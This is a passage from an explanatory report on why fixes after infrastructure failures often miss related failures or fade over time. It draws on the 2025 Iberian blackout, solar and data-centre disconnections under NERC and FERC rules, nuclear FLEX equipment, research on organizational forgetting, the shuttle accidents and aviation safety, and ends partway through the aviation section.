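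Spain has put part of the voltage fix into practice. According to Bialek, Red Eléctrica began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, and Spain adopted further rules in 2026. No comparable stress on the grid has tested whether the new arrangement works reliably.

In the meantime, the operator has relied on more gas plants to keep the grid stable. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reported that the regulator cut the company's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, citing its heavy use of gas and its forecasting errors. The regulator has good reason to control the cost, since customers pay for the gas. But if buying extra safety lowers the operator's income, the operator has a reason to buy less once public attention fades.

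Preparation for the next restart is less advanced. The CNMC judged the 2025 recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever fully tested the process, and that some plants in the restart plans were unavailable when operators needed them. The regulator asked Red Eléctrica to stop essential plants from being out for maintenance at the same time (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026). On October 1, 2026, the European Commission opened a case against Spain for failing to update its national plan for electricity crises, although the update had been due in January (RTVE, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta*, 2026).

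Other countries may need the same fixes. Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E's investigators also attributed a May 2025 blackout in North Macedonia to high voltage.

### The dispute over blame

The Spanish government's report of June 2025 blamed both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power generators. The energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that Red Eléctrica had planned poorly and that generators had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should have, according to pv magazine. Red Eléctrica rejected the criticism of its planning and said that power plants had disconnected improperly while voltage was within legal limits (Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*). The large power companies' association blames the operator, saying that it ran the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional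 generation and had not acted on repeated earlier warnings, as reported in Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

The panel's findings support part of each account, though it did not assign liability. Few conventional plants were controlling voltage, some of those performed below the required level, and some generators disconnected too early. These facts are compatible, so the companies can each be right about the other's failures.

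The CNMC began opening cases against Red Eléctrica and the power companies in April 2026. Only three concern alleged "very serious" breaches, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's for last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). The first fines it has prepared are for minor breaches, with a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026).

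Penalties could correct the old rule's lack of consequences, but companies facing possible penalties are also more careful about what they share. The panel recommends a permanent framework for exchanging data after an incident, so that legal negotiations do not delay the next investigation.

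## Fixes that prevent the last failure but not the next one

A fix can last for decades and work every time against the threat it was built for, yet give no protection against a related one. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, load shedding worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for falling frequency, and excessive voltage brought the grid down.

A failure mode is one specific way a system fails, and a failure class is a group of failure modes that share a mechanism. In the 1965 blackout, the failure mode was a relay at Niagara with too low a threshold, which Ontario Hydro could fix by raising it. The failure class was any protective setting that becomes dangerous because nobody reviews it as the load grows. Removing that class would have required regular reviews of every protective setting on the grid.

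Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organizations learn, drew a similar distinction in the 1970s. In single-loop learning, people correct an error while keeping their goals and assumptions, while in double-loop learning they also question the assumptions. Their standard example of single-loop learning is a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room falls below 68°F but cannot assess whether 68 is the right temperature. Repairing one failure mode usually takes only single-loop learning, but removing a whole class of failures often requires double-loop learning. Questioning assumptions does not guarantee a better answer, though. Congress rethought the purpose of emergency management after September 11, 2001, and according to Birkland, this made emergency management worse.

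### The cost of preparing for the expected threat

Even a well-planned defence can be fragile. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle described systems that designers or natural selection have tuned to perform well in a hazardous environment. These systems withstand the hazards they were designed for but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

A small example shows why. Suppose a system faces two threats, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its owner has one unit of protection to divide between them. The expected loss from each threat is its probability divided by the protection it gets. If the first threat gets a share *x*, the total is

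0.9/*x* + 0.1/(1 − *x*).

Extra protection against a threat with probability *p* reduces the loss at the rate *p*/*x*², where *x* is the existing protection against that threat. The best split makes this rate equal for both threats, so protection should be proportional to the square root of the probability. The square root of 0.9 is three times that of 0.1, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

| Protection against the two threats | Expected loss if the estimates are right | Expected loss if the probabilities swap |
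|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Compared with the even split, the optimized split reduces the loss by a fifth if the estimates are right, but nearly doubles it if the probabilities have swapped. The even split is better once the chance of a swap exceeds about 19%. A threat the owner never thought of gets no protection, and in this formula its loss has no upper limit.

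Carlson and Doyle's own example was a forest in which lightning strikes some areas more often than others. Firebreaks cost money, so the best plan puts many where lightning is common and few where it is rare. Most fires then stay small, but a strike where lightning is rare can burn a huge area. Fire sizes in their model follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they obtain this power law by assuming other power laws. The objection weakens their explanation of event sizes, but the two-threat example does not depend on that explanation.

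The outdoor boilers and turbines of Texas power plants fit the description fairly well. The design was reasonable, since hot summers come every year. But its benefit depended on an estimate of how rare severe cold would be, and on winterization to cover the remaining risk.

### A model in which blackouts prompt upgrades

Carlson and Doyle's designers optimize a system for fixed risks. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and colleagues modelled a grid that keeps changing, because demand grows and engineers respond to blackouts. They named the model OPA after the institutions behind it, which included Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Alaska. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), which applies OPA to the Balearic Islands, describes what happens on each simulated day:

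1. The model schedules power plants to meet demand.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing at random.
3. If a line fails, the model reroutes power over the remaining lines. Some may overload and fail in turn, and the model repeats this step until no more lines fail.
4. If more than 0.1% of demand goes unserved, the day counts as a blackout, and the model slightly raises the capacity of the lines that overloaded or failed.

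Demand grows slowly over the simulated years. If flow grows by 2% a year, a line at half its capacity reaches its limit in about 35 years. Spare capacity therefore shrinks during quiet periods, and blackouts restore some of it. The grid settles close to its limits, where most line failures do little harm but a few spread widely. Physicists call this self-organized criticality, because the system reaches the critical point without anyone steering it there.

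In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson simulated operators who tried to prevent blackouts by resolving overloaded lines, but could only handle a few at once. No line could fail from overload until a minimum number were overloaded. This made small blackouts rarer but large ones more frequent. In the model, small blackouts prompt upgrades, so with fewer of them the lines run closer to their limits. More lines are then close to failing when a disturbance is too big for the operators to handle.

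This result depends heavily on the upgrade rule. Real planners also strengthen lines before anything fails, because the N-1 rule requires it, so preventing a small blackout doesn't necessarily delay an upgrade. But companies often use new capacity to carry more trade, as they did in the 1990s, which pushes a grid back towards its limits without any blackout.

OPA's simplified power-flow calculation ignores voltage, so the model cannot simulate a collapse like Iberia's. The basic version also omits stalled alarm software, confused operators, and frost that disables dozens of plants in one night.

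Critics also question whether real grids organize themselves in this way. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) finds too little statistical evidence that they do. OPA produces a realistic mix of small and large blackouts, but so do models with other mechanisms. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) add in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* that some simulations produce only very small or very large blackouts, depending on how much overload a line tolerates and how overloaded lines fail.

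The simulations are therefore good evidence that a sensible measure can backfire, but poor evidence about which real measures do. In 2013 Dobson's own method, which used records to estimate how far line failures spread, was still too weak to evaluate particular upgrades. Such failures are so uncommon that a usable estimate needs years of records, he told IEEE Spectrum for *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* (2013).

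### Solar plants that disconnect during faults

North American regulators have spent ten years working on one type of failure, in which equipment disconnects from the grid during an ordinary fault when it should stay connected. A fault is usually a short circuit on a line. Relays normally isolate the line within a tenth of a second, and everything else should keep running. NERC first noticed this type of failure at solar plants, and it later appeared in data centres.

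| Date | Place | Power lost | What disconnected or cut output |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 16, 2016 | Southern California | 1,178 MW of solar | Inverters that misread frequency or paused at low voltage |
| October 9, 2017 | Southern California | 937 MW of solar | Inverters that reacted to very brief voltage spikes |
| May 9, 2021 | Odessa, Texas | 1,112 MW of solar | Several kinds of protection |
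| June 4, 2022 | Odessa, Texas | 1,709 MW of solar | Several kinds of protection |
| July 10, 2024 | Northern Virginia | About 1,500 MW of data centres | Mostly controls that count voltage dips |
| July 22, 2026 | Northern Virginia | About 3,800 MW of data centres | Controls that reacted to abnormal voltage |

In 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire caused 15 faults on power lines near Los Angeles. Relays cleared all of them normally, but four led to a loss of solar power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributed about 700 megawatts of the largest loss to a measurement error. The fault distorted the voltage wave, and some inverters calculated that the frequency had fallen below 57 hertz, the threshold at which they were set to disconnect within a hundredth of a second. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. About 450 megawatts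 more was lost when inverters stopped feeding power while voltage was low, which is called momentary cessation.

Part of the problem was that many manufacturers thought NERC's own standard, PRC-024, required generators to disconnect under conditions where it only allowed them to. Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses of solar power between August 2016 and May 2017.

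Manufacturers and owners corrected the frequency error within about a year. When another wildfire caused two faults in October 2017, no inverter disconnected because of frequency, according to NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). But other failures of the same kind still removed about 900 megawatts. Most of the inverters that disconnected did so because of voltage spikes lasting less than a sixtieth of a second. Many owners had misread the standard's voltage limits, just as manufacturers had misread its frequency limits. In fairness, NERC had published its first report only four months earlier.

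Two more losses followed in California in 2018. NERC issued guidelines on how inverters should behave, but they were voluntary. Its investigation of the 2021 disturbance near Odessa found that plant owners usually knew about the recommendations but were not following them, according to NAES's *Odessa Disturbance, NERC Report of Key Findings*.

Thirteen months later, a fault at the same location caused a larger but nearly identical event, according to NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance*. ERCOT (2022) reported that solar output dropped at 14 sites, nine of which had also lost output in 2021. Some inverters disconnected because they had a protection that trips when the timing of the voltage wave suddenly shifts. This protection is mainly for local networks, where it keeps a solar system from energizing a line that repair crews believe is dead. It was not required on the main grid, and the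 manufacturer recommended making it less sensitive or turning it off. But each plant's owner had to ask for the change, according to ERCOT's slides from that November.

Even failure modes that had been fixed sometimes recurred. Texas RE (2022) listed, among the findings of a recent report, problems that people thought they had addressed but that had turned up in equipment at newer plants. Correcting the settings at one plant doesn't protect the next if its owner installs inverters with the old settings.

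FERC issued Order No. 901 in October 2023, citing at least 12 documented disturbances, according to Perkins Coie, a law firm. FERC wrote in the order that the industry had known of the need to act "since at least 2016" (quoted in NERC, 2024). In July 2025, nearly nine years after the Blue Cut Fire, FERC approved PRC-029, a standard that requires inverter-based plants to ride through specified disturbances. The standard addresses the whole class of failure, because a plant has to stay connected whichever of its protective functions might have disconnected it. It includes exemptions for plants whose hardware cannot comply, and FERC (2025) told NERC to report later on how these exemptions affect reliability. Other standards under the order were still being drafted and voted on in August 2026, according to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Development Update for FERC Order 901*.

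### The same weakness in data centres

PRC-029 covers generators, but large customers can also disconnect during a fault. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kV line in Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one properly, but data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power.

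NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traced most of the loss to a control scheme that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the scheme moves the whole data centre to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at once. The loss came from an interaction between the line's reclosing sequence and the counting scheme that grid operators had not anticipated, though neither was faulty on its own.

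Frequency and voltage rise when a grid loses customers, the opposite of what happens when it loses power plants. The rise was harmless that evening, but the data centres stayed off for hours. Data centres dropped off on a similar scale in February 2025. In Texas, data centres that mine cryptocurrency have also cut their demand during faults, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counts 26 losses of load in the state over two years.

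A commentary in POWER Magazine points out that switching to backup is a success for the data centre because the computers keep running. The owner gets that benefit, while the disturbance affects everyone on the grid. The same externality discourages plant owners from hardening.

NERC's first responses were again advisory. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC set up a task force in August 2024, published its review of the Virginia incident in January 2025 and issued an alert that September. From the replies, it concluded that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. On May 1, 2026, it published another non-binding guideline. Three days later it listed seven essential actions in an alert at its highest level, which it had used only twice before (E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*). The alert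 went to grid companies because data centres were not subject to NERC's standards.

On July 16, 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first binding standards by the end of the year. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines."

Six days later a line in Northern Virginia failed, and about 3,800 megawatts of data centres disconnected. It was the largest such loss in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. The first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of about 1,100 megawatts, much as generators had disconnected in turn in Iberia. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The chairman of its operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, noted that wind and solar plants had once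 had the same problem. PJM had responded to that problem with voluntary guidelines in 2019.

Regulators have moved faster this time. FERC took about seven years after the Blue Cut Fire to order standards for inverters, but about two years after the first large load loss in Virginia to order them for data centres. Walton reported in October that NERC's draft would cover data centres and similar loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kV or above (*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

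But NERC planned its first phase without minimum ride-through requirements because it thought they needed more technical work (NERC, 2026). PJM expects them in 2027. Until then, regional rules may fill part of the gap. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that Texas has adopted ride-through requirements for large computing loads and that a draft NERC paper recommends them as a baseline for the continent. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) proposes its own requirements, with separate transition terms for projects that had begun formal studies or signed agreements before November 2026.

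A broader rule after 2016, requiring any large installation to stay connected through a properly cleared fault, might have covered data centres before they grew so large. The reasons against writing one were that far fewer data centres were big enough to matter, computers tolerate less voltage variation than many other loads, and NERC would first have had to bring data centres' owners under its rules. The shared mechanism is also easier to see in hindsight. But NERC had described it in detail by January 2025, and 18 months later a loss more than twice as large showed that most of the exposure remained.

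### Backup equipment for any cause

Nuclear regulators in the United States did address a whole class of failures after the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Without power, the operators could not cool the reactors, and three melted down.

A higher sea wall would have addressed the failure mode. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, ordered plants to reassess their flood and earthquake risks, but in March 2012 it also told them to prepare for an emergency without specifying the cause. Owners had to assume that every reactor on a site had lost alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at the same time, and to show that they could still cool the reactors and the spent-fuel pools. This was double-loop learning because it dropped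 the assumption that engineers could predict the worst flood.

The industry responded with a programme called FLEX. Each site keeps portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, with spares, away from the equipment they would replace. Crews can connect them at more than one point. Two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold further sets with standard fittings and can deliver them to any American plant within 24 hours. The same pump is useful after a flood, a tornado or a fire, so its value depends much less on predicting which will happen. In the two-threat example, this would be like protection that works against both threats.

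FLEX passes the first test, because the equipment exists and inspectors have checked it. The Commission turned the order into a permanent regulation in 2019. Most plants finished installation by about the end of 2016, so the programme is only now reaching the ten-year mark. No American plant has since faced an emergency like Fukushima's, so the result of the third test is not yet known.

A flood or earthquake severe enough to make the equipment necessary could also prevent crews from using it, because they have to reach it and connect it by hand before the plant's batteries run down. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a proposed requirement that owners protect it against floods and earthquakes as severe as the newer estimates, which are sometimes higher than the older ones. The majority preferred to deal with those risks plant by plant. If a site's older estimate is too low, a flood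 could disable both the installed generators and the portable ones, and the crew would have to wait for help from Memphis or Phoenix.

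## How organizations forget the lessons of disasters

Organizational forgetting is the loss of knowledge or practices that an organization once had. For example, the portable pumps at American nuclear plants will help in an emergency, possibly decades after Fukushima, only if the crew on duty knows how to connect them. In *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, Broekema (2025) argues that organizations learn quickly during and just after a crisis, then gradually lose what they learned, so their performance in the next crisis depends partly on how much time has passed since the last one. Some of this loss is harmless, because lessons go out of date.

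Organizations can forget the lessons of a disaster in at least four ways: people leave, no one reads the records, spending shifts back toward output, and staff gradually stop following rules that are still on paper.

### People leave

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and safety adviser, wrote, "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memories" (quoted in Macleod's *Stories to keep us safe*, 2020). In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he described how similar accidents recur in the same company every ten years or so, as the people involved move to other jobs.

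A reorganization can have the same effect much faster. Macleod describes how Bayer CropScience cut its technical advisers without making sure it kept their knowledge of the hazards. Someone who had never run the plant then advised on a major rebuild, and in 2008 an explosion during start-up killed two people. Esso kept the engineers for its Longford gas plant in Australia but moved them to another site. They still answered specific questions but had fewer general conversations with the operators. An explosion at the plant in 1998 also killed two people.

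The best-known measurements come from *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), in which Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006 in a sample of 20,864 American coal mines. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85% for two years. The improvement then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before, according to BYU. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7% for a year.

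Madsen's data could not show why the improvement faded, but he suspected staff turnover, which was 37% a year in the industry. If all employees were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those present at an accident would still be there five years later. The real share is probably higher, because new employees tend to leave sooner than veterans.

Mines also learned from accidents elsewhere, as a fatal accident reduced the risk at other American mines by 2.5% to 3%. This effect grew after three or four years, probably because of new regulation, and then tapered off. The sample averages about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year nationwide. An 85% reduction at one mine prevents far fewer, since Madsen put a typical mine's risk at one fatal accident in 250 years. The national estimate may be too high, because it is hard to believe that every fatal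 accident prevents another one each year for several years.

A later study casts doubt on the 85% too. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) followed American underground mines from 2000 to 2014. In the first year after a death at a mine, inspectors visited 31% more often. In the second year, less severe accidents there fell by 14%, but severe accidents and deaths did not change significantly. Severe accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a real improvement.

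Disasters, which the researchers defined as accidents that killed five or more people, had wider effects. In the second year after a disaster, less severe accidents at other mines in the same state fell by 18% and deaths by 80%. The 80% figure is uncertain because deaths at those mines had also been unusually low in some of the quarters before the disaster. The researchers found no lasting reduction in any type of accident.

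Power companies may retain lessons longer than coal mines because they generally keep their staff longer and rely more on equipment than on constant vigilance. But power companies also get fewer reminders. The mines in Madsen's sample together had a fatal accident about every nine days, whereas Texas went ten years between its last two freezes that caused blackouts.

### Records go unread

Written reports outlast the people who wrote them, but they help only if someone finds and uses them. *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) lists four major chemical accidents between 2013 and 2020 for which public reports of earlier accidents already contained relevant lessons. One was the 2013 explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas. Investigators of earlier accidents had already described the danger of contaminated ammonium nitrate. Several accident databases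 are free to use, but they differ in language and in how they classify accidents, and many entries name only the part that broke. The four cases leave out any accidents that companies prevented by reading such reports.

Barry Throness chose incidents from his company's safety database and interviewed employees to see what they remembered. After three years, almost nobody remembered an incident except those directly involved and those who had carried out the fixes, according to *How to Communicate Accidents*, a note from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). Employees forgot even incidents that the company had written up at length and used to redesign its training.

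This finding probably applies to power plants and control rooms, which also depend on written notices. But it comes from one company and concerns memory of the incident, not whether the fix still worked. A technician, for example, can test a heating cable every autumn without knowing which freeze prompted the test.

Even after a thorough response, lessons can also fail to reach the next project. After the loss of a Delta rocket in 1986, the American launch industry inspected the wiring on its existing boosters, tested how insulation wears and developed tools to prevent damage. Twelve years later, a wiring fault destroyed another rocket, according to The Space Review.

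### Budgets drift back to output

Safety work competes for money and attention with work that brings in revenue. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, 2015) develops a theory of this competition from NASA's two space shuttle accidents and tests it on drug companies. Of the 146 companies that introduced drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004, 48 had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Over time they became less cautious and turned their attention back to innovation.

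UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* calls the drop in patent applications significant but gives no figure. Polidoro said nothing in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at both goals. However, patents and trials measure where a company puts its effort, not how safe its drugs are. A company that has just lost a product may also file fewer patents because it has less money. The pattern probably fits a power plant owner in a competitive market better than a regulated utility that can charge customers for upkeep.

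Extra caution in coal mines can be expensive. In the second year after a disaster in the same state, output per hour worked fell by 11%. Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued a life at $6.5 million and estimated that the lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the safety gains. On their figures, the two would be equal only if a life were valued at nearly $18 million. A manager who later relaxes precautions may therefore remember the disaster but have decided that the extra safety costs too much.

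### Practice slips while the rules stay on paper

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance, in which practice slips without anyone deciding to lower the standard. People repeatedly see a result that departs from what the design allows, nothing terrible happens, and they come to accept it as normal. The book is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

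Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters against hot gas. Under the original design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. Later flights also damaged the rings, sometimes more severely, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and each decision to accept the damage made the next one easier. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying because cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. They could not prove this with the data they had, and their managers overruled them.

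Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules. They had reviewed the damage through the official procedures and recorded why they accepted it. An inspector who checked only that the paperwork was complete would have found little wrong.

The same thing happened with the foam that insulated the shuttle's fuel tank. NASA's requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights, and repairing the damage became routine maintenance. In October 2002, foam damaged a booster during the launch of Atlantis. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that NASA did little to follow up because it considered the mission a success. In January 2003, foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing another crew of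 seven. The investigation board, which Vaughan assisted, concluded that NASA had not corrected the institutional failures behind the Challenger accident.

NASA's technical fix lasted better than its institutional one. After Challenger, it redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the joint caused no accident in the 110 launches that followed. NASA also created a safety office at headquarters, but the safety staff working on the shuttle still depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

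Spain's repeated high voltage before the 2025 blackout resembles the foam strikes, but Red Eléctrica was seeking a new rule, so it had not simply accepted the problem as normal. Vaughan's concept is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Engineers accept many small departures from a design that never cause harm, and they cannot use the concept to predict which one will.

### How quickly knowledge fades

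Madsen and Vinit Desai tried to measure the rate of forgetting in the rocket industry. They studied more than 4,600 launches, 426 of which failed, in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. Organizations with past failures were less likely to fail again. After one year, organizations had kept 89% of the knowledge they gained from failures but only 34% of the knowledge from successes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. If they kept losing 11% a year, about 31% of a lesson from a failure would remain after ten years.

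These figures may be unreliable because of a flaw in the usual statistical method, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. Bennett and Snyder tested the method on random data with a constant 1% failure rate, in which nobody learned anything. The results still tended to show a statistically significant effect of past failures making future ones less likely.

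The error comes from how the counts of past successes and failures build up. The attempts after the third failure, up to and including the fourth, must be a run of successes that ends in one failure. That failure comes when the number of past successes is highest, so success appears to cause failure. The same is true of every such run. But the overall failure rate is constant, so the calculation offsets this false effect by making past failures appear protective.

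Looking only at the last few attempts avoids the error. Bennett and Snyder used this approach on about 112,000 American liver transplants and found little evidence that hospitals learned from patients' deaths. They do not claim to refute the earlier studies, whose adjustments may reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai's model, for example, let the effect of old experience fade over time. Still, the 89% is weak evidence until someone repeats the analysis with a sounder method. Rocket companies also find out at the next launch whether a fix works, while a power plant's winterization may go untested for years.

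Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied where people founded 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic, before and after seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest river or stream than they had before it. Over the next 25 years, they founded them at roughly the earlier height again. Fanta and colleagues think the memory faded as the eyewitnesses died.

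There are reasons to doubt that explanation. New settlements moved uphill even more in the comparison area outside the basin of the Vltava, the river whose floods the study used, although many of the same floods probably struck there too. The share of new settlements inside mapped flood zones, a more direct measure of danger, was not significantly lower after floods. Fanta and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have remembered the floods and still chosen to live near the water they needed every day.

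The timescale makes the study relevant to rare threats such as extreme cold. But most of these villages were founded long before anyone systematically mapped flood zones, so the results provide little evidence of how long a lesson lasts when a regulator is required to enforce it.

### Why quiet years are misleading

Forgetting is partly rational, because a long period without failures can be evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that, after a disaster, an owner thinks an unprotected plant has either a 10% or a 1% chance of failing each year, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the risk is high, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if it is low. After ten such years, the probability that the risk is high is therefore

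0.35/(0.35 + 0.90) ≈ 0.28.

After 20 quiet years it falls to about 13%. The owner can reasonably spend less on protection than just after the disaster.

This reasoning fails if the owner has installed a safeguard that works. The plant would then run without trouble whether the underlying risk was high or low, so the quiet years provide no evidence about that risk and the estimate should stay at 50%. An owner who overlooks this may conclude that the safeguard was never necessary and stop maintaining it. Owners can avoid this mistake by recording stresses as well as failures. A night cold enough to freeze an unheated pipe is evidence for keeping the heating, even if the plant ran normally.

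Safer organizations have fewer accidents to learn from. In a computer simulation described in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis found that organizations that put more emphasis on safety made fewer errors and so gained less knowledge from failure. The simulation shows how this could happen but does not test it with new data.

### What slows forgetting

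Regular inspections help because they continue whether or not anyone at the site remembers the disaster. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite research showing that randomized workplace safety inspections reduced injuries without reducing sales or employment. The random selection makes this strong evidence for inspections in general. But they also cite a study that found very small effects from mine safety enforcement, and in their own study they found no significant change in severe accidents after inspections increased. NASA's experience suggests that inspectors should examine the equipment as well as the paperwork.

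Rules should also include their reasons. Broekema notes that employees may keep following a procedure after forgetting why it exists, which makes it harder to adapt to a new situation. The 1965 blackout shows the danger, because the people operating the system did not know about the relay setting that started it. The argument is convincing, but it rests on cases like this one rather than trials.

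Kletz recommended that each plant keep a "memory book" of accident reports, but Throness's interviews suggest that a book will achieve little unless people use it regularly. Physical reminders may work better. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years. Only one survived in public memory, and the paper suggests this is partly because German towns put up many flood marks and plaques after it. People may also have remembered that flood because chroniclers wrote more about it.

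Drills let employees practise a response instead of reading about it. Broekema recommends regular exercises because crisis skills fade without use and are hard to write down. In Throness's study, the people who had carried out the fixes were among the few who still remembered the incident. This fits Broekema's advice but does not show that drills also help people remember. A drill can also reveal that a pump no longer starts or a hose no longer fits.

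The most durable fixes depend least on memory. In *Never Again*, McCavit, Grounds and O'Neal (2018) complain that companies often take "learning from incidents" literally instead of asking what they could change to prevent a repeat. Kletz promoted inherently safer design, which removes or reduces a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. A chemical plant can store less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions or simplify the process. Similarly, putting a power plant's boilers indoors helps protect them from frost even if the staff have forgotten the last freeze.

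The shuttle's redesigned joint supports this approach, though a single success doesn't show how often design changes last. Later modifications can also undo them if nobody remembers the assumptions behind the original design. In one of Macleod's cases, a company's purchasing department switched to a cheaper supplier of a hazardous liquid without consulting the plant. The new supplier's haulier used a taller trailer, which demolished the unloading gantry on the first delivery.

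## Aviation, nuclear power, railways and bridges compared

Commercial aviation provides the strongest evidence that accidents lead to lasting fixes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that an airline passenger worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance per boarding of dying in a crash or an attack in 1968–77. By 2018–22 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, a 39-fold improvement. American nuclear plants also became much more reliable after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Railways and bridges in the United States have a weaker record, although the federal agency that investigates their accidents also investigates airline accidents.

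### How airlines learn from accidents and close calls

Congress created that agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully separate in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The department regulates transport and runs air traffic control, so its own decisions can contribute to an accident.

The NTSB can only recommend changes. Binding requirements usually come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or modify a type of aircraft by a deadline. After the deadline, an airline may not fly a plane that hasn't had the required work. A grounded plane earns nothing, so the airline that has to pay for the repair also loses money by delaying it.

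Manufacturers sometimes act without an order. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people on board, because part of the mechanism that controls the tail had unscrewed in flight and a small lock ring was missing. The manufacturer changed its manual so that mechanics replace the ring every time they take the mechanism apart, instead of judging whether the old one is still good. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the board closed its three recommendations to the manufacturer in April 2026.

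Airlines and regulators also learn from flights that land safely. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In response, NASA started a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA removes the names from each report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This reduces the fear of fines that discourages reporting in other industries.

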